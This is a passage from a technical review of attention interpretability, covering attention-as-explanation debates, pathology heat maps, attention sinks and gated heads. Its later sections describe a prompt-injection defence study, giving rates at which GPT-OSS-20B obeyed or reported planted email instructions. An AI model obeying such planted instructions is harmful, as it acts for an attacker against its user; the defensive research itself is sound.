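Any two columns differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Multiplying these numbers by the words' values gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, so the second word's weight can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1 without changing the output. With weights A, the second word gets 60% of the attention, but deleting it and rescaling the other weights leaves the output at 2. Deleting the third word instead, which gets 20%, lowers the output to 1.75.

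In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated the number of independent directions in which an attention head's weights can change without changing its output. Keeping the output fixed imposes one equation for each of the d numbers in a value vector, and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 imposes one more. With n tokens, that leaves at least n − d − 1 directions. The example above has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. In BERT-Base, where d is 64, a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions and one of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. The step may have to be very small if one token already has nearly all the attention.

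To fix this, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that the values cancel and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for all three columns. These numbers don't add up to 1, and in other cases some may be negative, so they are harder to read as shares of attention. For texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention usually equals the ordinary weights, and the two diverge as texts get longer. BERT's middle layers give a lot of weight to the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention, so it has no influence on the output.

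Non-uniqueness shows that a heat map of attention weights can change completely without affecting the prediction. However, a head computes only one set of weights for each text, and its queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative only if the head could compute it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the weights in trained models can vary this much without changing the prediction.

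### Shuffled and adversarial weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two requirements for treating attention as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information from the whole text. An attention layer combines these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The datasets included film reviews, newsgroup posts, hospital records, pairs of sentences, and questions about news articles.

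They measured importance by gradients, with the attention weights held fixed, and by deleting each word in turn. Kendall's τ, which compares the rankings, is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.37 means they put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. Where the table gives a range, the average differed between classes.

| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, deletion | Separate words, gradient |
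|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| News questions (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Agreement was modest for the LSTM and much better for the model that kept the words separate. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM mixes information from different words before the attention step. A weight on "movie" may actually reflect information that the LSTM carried over from "waste".

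Gradients and deletion are also imperfect standards. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work that found little agreement among a range of importance measures, so disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention, except on the sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace also concede that τ includes the order of many irrelevant words, which may hide better agreement about the few that matter.

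To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in text classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

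The classifier gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heat map highlighted "waste". Adversarial weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same probability, and shuffling the original weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. In other texts too, the search for adversarial weights often found some that differed from the original weights by close to the maximum possible divergence. The main exception was diabetes classification, where moving attention away from the few words that clearly indicate the disease changed the prediction a great deal when a hospital record contained them.

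These results show that a prediction need not have come from the particular weights in the heat map. They don't show that "waste" was unimportant to the original model, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. The tolerance also allows large changes in the score when a prediction is confident. If the score behind the film review's probability fell from −4.6 to −10, the probability would fall from 0.01 to almost 0, which counts as no change under the test.

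### How many weights have to go

Serrano and Smith removed items from the attention layer, as in the toy assistant above, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did not invent new weights. They used questions sorted into ten topics and reviews from three websites sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their models attended to whole sentences and others to single words.

In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually didn't change the decision. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed it. In 8% to 12%, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing a random one didn't. The highest weight was therefore better than chance at identifying a sentence that affected the decision.

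This alone is weak evidence against attention, because a review may contain several negative sentences that each support the same decision. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared several orders of removal. With a good order, the decision should change after few removals.

Removing items in order of attention was often faster than removing them at random, but often slower than using an order based on the gradient, which estimates how much the model's confidence in its decision depends on each weight. Unlike the weight, the gradient takes the item's content into account. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order.

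As in Jain and Wallace's comparison, the results depended on how much the model mixed information between words before the attention layer. Among models that attended to single words, decisions changed much sooner when each word's vector contained information only from the word and its close neighbours than when a recurrent network had spread information across the whole text. Without any mixing, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. The same mixing weakens masks applied late in an image model, as described in the section on how information gets around a gate.

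The experiment shows that attention weights don't reliably rank importance in these classifiers, at least for the final attention layer. It doesn't test whether the weights are informative when used in some other way, or whether the results apply to tasks with many possible outputs, such as translation, where almost any removal might change the output.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes attention weights using parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. An average film review has 179 words, so it is not surprising that the search could reproduce a single probability by adjusting 179 numbers.

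They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers:

1. Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
2. Train eight models from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any adversary.
3. Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word separately, to see whether they point to informative words.
4. Train a complete model to make the same predictions as the original while its weights differ as much as possible.

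The first test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from the original evidence. If a classifier can do without learned attention, finding that shuffled weights barely change its predictions is weak evidence about attention in general.

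Across models trained from different random starting points, the attention weights were similar on short film-review sentences. They already varied a great deal on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the adversarial weights on those records less remarkable. The variation is also a problem for anyone using the heat maps, because retraining the same classifier could highlight different words. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022), which tests attention on artificial data where the important items are known, therefore recommends combining several models.

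The next table combines F1 scores from the other tests. The scores for the trained adversary are from the setting Wiegreffe and Pinter used when they passed its weights to the simpler model.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
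| LSTM, trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights can't be arbitrary, since a model with no access to context could use them. This is evidence that they tend to mark informative words, but it doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before setting its weights, so their pattern might encode some information about the text, much as the masks described earlier could encode a digit.

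The trained adversary partly supports each side. On full reviews, it predicted as well as the original LSTM, although its weights diverged from the original ones by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. A complete model computed these alternative weights, which answers the objection that nobody had shown such a model to exist. But when the simpler model used the adversarial weights, its score fell to 0.700, so the ordinary weights contained information that the adversarial ones lacked. On the diabetes data, a divergence this large reduced the adversary's accuracy, but a milder version with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original F1 score.

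Neither result establishes what the original LSTM relied on. The adversary is a different model, trained to have different attention weights, so its existence doesn't make the original's heat map false. But it does show that good predictions don't guarantee that the highlighted words are the informative ones.

### Faithful, plausible and exclusive explanations

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "explanation". A faithful explanation must identify what caused the output, while a plausible one only has to convince people. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers ask only for plausibility, and that heat maps can meet this standard even if very different weights would give the same prediction. Testing plausibility requires human judges, which neither Wiegreffe and Pinter nor Jain and Wallace used.

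The film reviews with planted question marks, described above, show why the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters for spurious features. If a classifier relies on the question marks, a heat map that highlights "hate" is plausible but not faithful, while a faithful map would highlight the question marks and a reader might dismiss it as nonsense. A developer who judges maps by how sensible they look would approve the first one and miss the shortcut.

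A prediction can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a review contains the words "terrible" and "lame", and either is enough for the classifier to call it negative. An attention map that highlights only "terrible" gives one sufficient reason, which may be all a reader wants to know. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide an explanation in this sense, and that finding another doesn't make the first one false.

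One sufficient reason for a prediction isn't enough for suppression, because a developer also needs to know whether the classifier would act on the question marks. An attention map that correctly highlights "terrible" can't rule that out. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accept that the stricter requirement makes sense for someone who wants to understand how a model as a whole turns inputs into outputs.

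### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suggested that the conflicting results came from the choice of task. They argue that when a classifier reads a single text, attention is just a gate, because it computes each word's score from that word's vector and a fixed learned vector. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the second text. For example, a question determines which words of an article matter.

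They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either in both training and testing or only in testing. They also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal throughout | Equal in testing | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
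| Film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| News questions (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Attention is essential for the last three tasks, but the size of the losses partly reflects the models' design. In the model for sentence pairs, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence. The second sentence affects the result only through the weights, so making them equal removes its influence. Accuracy then falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the most heavily weighted words caused a particular answer.

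People also checked the three most heavily weighted words in 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, without being told which were which. On film reviews, they judged the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but shuffling reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On simple questions about short stories, they judged the original words relevant in 98.5% of cases, and shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%. The film-review attention maps were therefore plausible, but the classifier's accuracy depended little on the weights.

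A likely reason that altering attention weights matters so little is that a film review contains many words that point to the same answer, so most sets of weights lead to it. In a picture of a duck in a forest, the two regions point to different answers, so the weights can determine which one the classifier gives. Calling attention a gate doesn't by itself explain the small effect, because Chew and Wang's attention module also reads a single input, yet predictions with it depended much less on the digit than they did after retraining the last layer alone.

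The result for single texts also doesn't hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially on single texts too. BERT uses attention to compute the tokens' vectors in every layer, so shuffling the weights disrupts the whole computation.

### Heat maps on pathology slides

In pathology, people may act on the weights. A system divides a slide into hundreds or tens of thousands of patches, and an attention layer of the kind Ilse and colleagues introduced pools them into a prediction. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) expects the highlighted regions to guide pathologists and speed up diagnosis. Researchers also use heat maps of the weights to look for biomarkers, features of the tissue that indicate a disease or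 its likely course. If the map is unfaithful, a pathologist may examine the wrong region or trust a model that relies on an artefact.

Brunner and colleagues' counting argument is especially relevant to the set-up in *GCE-MIL* (2026), where each patch has a vector of 1,024 numbers. With 10,000 patches, the weights can change in at least 10,000 − 1,024 − 1 = 8,975 independent ways without changing the pooled vector or, therefore, the prediction.

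Attention maps can also mislead because researchers commonly rescale the weights on each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a healthy slide has 1,000 patches with weights between 0.0008 and 0.0012, all close to the equal share of 0.001. After rescaling, its top patch is as bright as the top patch on a slide with a tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports this kind of error in example slides, where the attention maps of tumour-free tissue always contained strong false-positive regions. Maps based on an estimated tumour probability for each patch avoided most of these regions.

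An attention weight has no sign, so a patch may have a high weight whether it is evidence for or against cancer, and the map shows both in the same colour. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low weights can also contribute substantially to the prediction.

Experiments that alter the tissue in an image give more direct evidence. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, which adds or removes patches and measures how the prediction changes. In models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer, attention maps often highlighted regions that didn't directly influence the prediction. The same tests suggested that the models could miss small tumours and be misled by tumour-free tissue, the errors a developer would most want an explanation to reveal.

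Other methods may produce better maps. *xMIL* (2024) traces a prediction back through the network to each patch and separates evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. It did consistently better than earlier explanation methods in faithfulness tests on four pathology datasets. But the researchers were testing their own method, and much of the criticism of attention in this field also comes from researchers testing their own methods.

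Many checks of attention still measure plausibility. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists confirmed that the heat maps were "qualitatively consistent" with tumour regions. This check, like the overlap scores described earlier, shows only where the model attends.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Chaszczewicz described the debate over attention as open, and researchers still disagree. Much recent pathology research starts from the weaknesses of attention. *ReaMIL* (2026) warns that highly weighted patches may be redundant or partly spurious, and may not be enough to reproduce the prediction. It proposes training the model to select a small set of patches, then measuring how few it needs to reach a confident prediction.

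Practice has changed less. The August 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* still says attention highlights "decision-driving patches". In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers widely use heat maps to check models and discover biomarkers but have barely investigated whether the maps are valid. They developed a way to evaluate heat maps without extra labels and used it to compare six explanation methods.

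The 2019 experiments remain the most detailed on text, but most used recurrent networks with one or two attention layers. Their figures don't apply directly to current transformers, which have many layers and heads. Transformers still have the same difficulty, because they also mix information between tokens before their later layers assign attention weights.

Some researchers now test faithfulness separately for each model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares attention maps with gradient-based maps in two tests. The first removes image patches in order from highest-ranked to lowest, and the second adds them to an empty image in the same order. If a map is more faithful, the model's confidence should fall faster in the first test and recover faster in the second. The missingness bias described earlier can affect both tests.

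## What attention weights and gates show about a language model

Most text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer just before the output, so one set of weights determined how much of each word reached the final step. A language model computes far more sets. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 attention heads, and each computes a set of weights at every position in the text. Each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 2.6 billion weights.

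To draw a heat map from attention weights, you have to pick one head or average over many. Suppose a layer has 64 heads, and one of them puts 90% of its attention on the word "send" while each of the others puts 1% on it. The average is 2.4%. If that one head determines whether the assistant sends money, the averaged map won't show that.

A weight in an early layer is also many steps away from the output, and information can mix between tokens or bypass the layer on the way, so the classifier results don't carry over directly to transformers. Shuffling the attention weights harmed BERT's performance much more than a film-review classifier's. Transformers evidently depend more on attention, but a single weight may reveal less about why the model gave its answer.

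### Weight times vector length

A weight also has to be read together with the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

y_i = Σ α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight on token j, and f(x_j) is the vector that the head would add if that token had all the weight. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, α_ij · ‖f(x_j)‖. In this invented example, a head reads a film review. The separator is a special token that BERT places at the end of each passage.

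| Token | Weight | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| terrible | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| film | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A heat map of the weights would highlight the separator, even though "terrible" contributes almost four times as much. The same thing happened with the toy assistant, where "send" had a small weight but a very large value after the attacker reworded the page.

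Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator token often got very large attention weights, but its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also reduced the influence of common words, mainly through shorter vectors. The rarer a word was, the longer its vector tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), while its weight had almost no relation to how common it was (0.06).

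They also checked the measure against human judgments. They trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the largest contribution. The rate for fast_align, an older program built for this task, was 28.4%.

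A vector's length still doesn't show its effect. If one head adds +3 for a token and another adds −3, both contributions are large but the token has no net effect. Kobayashi and colleagues account for this by adding the vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length. Their method can't show whether later layers use the result.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token acts as an attention sink, receiving weight that isn't needed on other tokens. In language models that write text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must assign its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

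Suppose none of ten tokens is relevant to an attention head. If all ten scores are equal, the head outputs the average of their value vectors, which adds noise. If the first token's score is 6 and the others are 0, the first token gets 97.8% of the attention. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token has unusually small value vectors in LLaMA3-8B. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the model's heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the attention can't have depended on the first token's meaning. Sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention instead of softmax.

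*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger. It can't produce the zeros by shrinking the value vectors of the other tokens, because it needs those vectors to compute the average when the trigger appears. ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, solves the task without a sink.

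Some real heads behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but inactive on Wikipedia text.

A bright first token on a heat map may therefore mean only that the head is idle. Leaving that token out and rescaling the rest doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-token example, the other nine tokens share 2.2% of the attention, and rescaling would make them appear to share all of it.

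### Gated attention layers

A gate on a head's output gives the head another way to stay idle. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained language models with such gates from the start. At each position, a sigmoid of the current token's vector sets the gate, which multiplies the head's output. These gates can fall almost to zero, whereas the factors in AttentionSwitch stay above 0.2.

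The comparison covers several designs in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. The table gives the average gate value and the average share of attention on the first token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
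| Gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Gates on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Same gate values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

In one layer, the best gate design reduced the first token's share of attention from 83% to 4%. Heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, largely disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the query token, and the gate's value could come close to zero. This fits the idea that the sink lets a head add almost nothing to the output. The best design also raised the model's MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%.

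Removing the attention sink makes the attention weights less lopsided, but a heat map of those weights doesn't show the effect of the gate. If the gate is at 0.05, a token with 60% of a head's attention contributes only 3% of its value vector. A fair measure of the token's contribution would multiply the gate, the attention weight and the length of the value vector. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the weights in their gated models explain the output any better.

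### Boosting attention to function words

If attention weights show what a language model relies on, raising them should change its behaviour predictably. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, which range from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby words and help carry it forward through a sentence.

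They ran six experiments. The first four looked for signs of this role:

1. They measured how attention falls with distance. At 50 tokens, the average weight was 79% to 90% lower than at 5 tokens, depending on the model.
2. They replaced function words with line breaks. In OPT-1.3B, losing prepositions usually did more harm than losing the same number of other words, but the other models showed no such consistent pattern.
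3. They inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. With the target word 80 tokens away, this lowered the probability GPT-2 gave it by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029.
4. They measured how common function words are. About 96% to 98% of the other words lay within the estimated reach of one.

In the fifth experiment, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention itself by adding a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers. They report that the average attention weight at these positions rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

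The models mostly did not improve as predicted. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant change. LLaMA-3B did up to 5.0 percentage points worse, though this result comes from only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B did up to 2.8 points better at short distances and up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not control it, and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors.

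This conclusion warrants caution. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's share by 7.4 before rescaling, so function words that began with 20% of a head's attention should end with about 65%. A rise of 16% to 24% is surprisingly small by comparison. The starting values are close to the averages for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included other words. It also covered only tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern longer distances. The description of the experiment doesn't define the score behind the percentage points, so it is hard to tell what behaviour changed.

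The sixth experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-1B 58.5%. LLaMA-1B's lower score is to be expected, because its attention falls more steeply, but Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention is lower. This is better evidence for their view, but the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, which may explain the improvement.

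The study gives a reason not to treat average attention as a measure of importance, but it doesn't show that redirecting attention has no effect. The gates of Shilov and colleagues redirected attention and greatly reduced successful injections. Training chose a separate gate setting for each head based on its effect on the answers, whereas the study applied the same boost to function words everywhere.

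### Fitting a gate to each head

Learned gates are in some ways easier to interpret than raw weights because there are fewer of them, and a fixed gate has the same value for every prompt. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses gates only to study a model. It freezes the model, multiplies each attention head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts these numbers to maximize the probability of the correct text for a given task.

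A gate that ends near 1 could mean that the head helps, or only that nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore first fit the gates without any extra pressure, then continue from that point in two ways. One adds a slight push towards 1, giving a value G⁺, and the other a slight push towards 0, giving G⁻. They score each head as follows:

- facilitating = G⁻
- interfering = 1 − G⁺
- irrelevant = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

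The next table applies these formulas to three heads with invented gate values.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Head A's gate stays open even when pushed to close, so the head helps with the task. Head B's gate stays closed even when pushed to open, so that head does harm. Head C's gate moves whichever way it is pushed, so that head makes little difference.

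Nam and colleagues tested the scores by switching heads off in four Llama 3 models, on tasks in mathematics, grammar and common sense. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads had almost no effect. The scores therefore predict the effects of intervening, which the attention weights in the 2019 classifiers often did not.

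But a head's role often changed from one fit to the next. On the grammar task, only 1.2% of the heads in the smallest model counted as facilitating in all ten runs, while 72.1% did so in at least one. Roles were more stable on mathematics, where the figures were 38.3% and 81.1%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads that can each do the task. If two heads supply the same information, the push towards 0 can close the gate on either one, and chance may decide which. In a single fit, one head would then appear essential and the other irrelevant.

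Nam and colleagues also tested whether following instructions and learning from examples depend on different heads. They fitted gates that made a model fail at five word tasks when the prompt gave examples, but still succeed when it gave an instruction. They also fitted gates for the reverse case, and tried both sets on a sixth task, forming plurals and singulars. When they suppressed instruction-following, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction but only to 92% with examples. When they suppressed learning from examples, accuracy with an instruction also fell, from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities seem to share some heads.

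This gives some support to the idea behind Shilov and colleagues' gates, that a model can have less access to planted instructions without losing its other skills. But Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds which heads matter for a task, not why they matter or what they compute.

### Heads whose gates favour untrusted text

Shilov and colleagues also used their gates to form a hypothesis about what some heads do. For each head, they compared the gate values that apply when a trusted token, such as part of the answer, reads trusted and untrusted text:

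shift = log(gate for trusted text) − log(gate for untrusted text)

Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 give a shift of +2.2, away from the web page, and gates of 0.5 and 0.8 give a shift of −0.47, towards it. Most heads had positive shifts, as expected of a defence against injections, but a minority had negative shifts. Shilov and colleagues suggested that these heads help the model detect injections.

To test this, they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails containing injections and report any planted instructions. They switched off the gates on one group of heads at a time. The table shows how often the model obeyed an instruction to send an email and how often it reported the injection.

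| Gates left on | Obeyed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that shift attention away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that shift attention towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The model reported more than twice as many injections with only the gates that favour untrusted text as with no gates. This result supports the hypothesis. The gate values alone could not have supported it, as Shilov and colleagues recognise when they discuss Llama's gates.

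Switching off a gate returns its head to normal but doesn't remove the head, so the test doesn't show what the heads themselves do. More attention to the emails might just make the model more likely to comment on anything unusual in them. Opening the gates of a random group of heads by the same amount would help check this, as would counting false alarms on harmless emails. Switching off the heads with negative shifts would test more directly whether the model needs them to detect injections.

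The direction in which a gate moved attention was also a poor guide to its effect on safety. Both groups of gates reduced the share of injections the model obeyed by about the same amount, although one group moved attention away from the emails and the other towards them. All the rates were below 1%, however, so this test can't show which gates protect the model against stronger attacks.

With the complete defence, the model also warned its user about only 3.11% of the injections, compared with 11.03% without gates. A developer who wants both protection and warnings would need to measure them separately.

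### What a gate value specifies

A channel gate has an exact meaning. It is a fixed factor on one route between channels in one head, and a developer can look up its value without running the model.

A gate's value doesn't show where the removed attention goes. Suppose one head gives 50% of its attention to the first token (an attention sink), 10% to the user's request and 40% to a web page. A gate of 0.1 on the page raises the request's share only to 16%, because most of the removed attention goes to the first token, whose share rises to 78%. In another head, where the request starts with 50% and the first token with 10%, the same gate raises the request's share to 78%.

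A gate's value also does not show how the gate affects later layers. Shilov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from GPT-OSS-20B's internal vectors whether a token came from the user or from a tool. With the gates on, the classifiers identified tool output more accurately and rated planted instructions as less like the user's words. This change comes from all the gates acting together, so it cannot be seen in any single gate's value.

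A gate value describes one route for information and doesn't show the model's reasoning. In the email test with all gates on, GPT-OSS-20B usually neither obeyed the injection nor reported it. The gate values don't show whether it recognised the planted text as an attack and said nothing, or never treated the text as an instruction.
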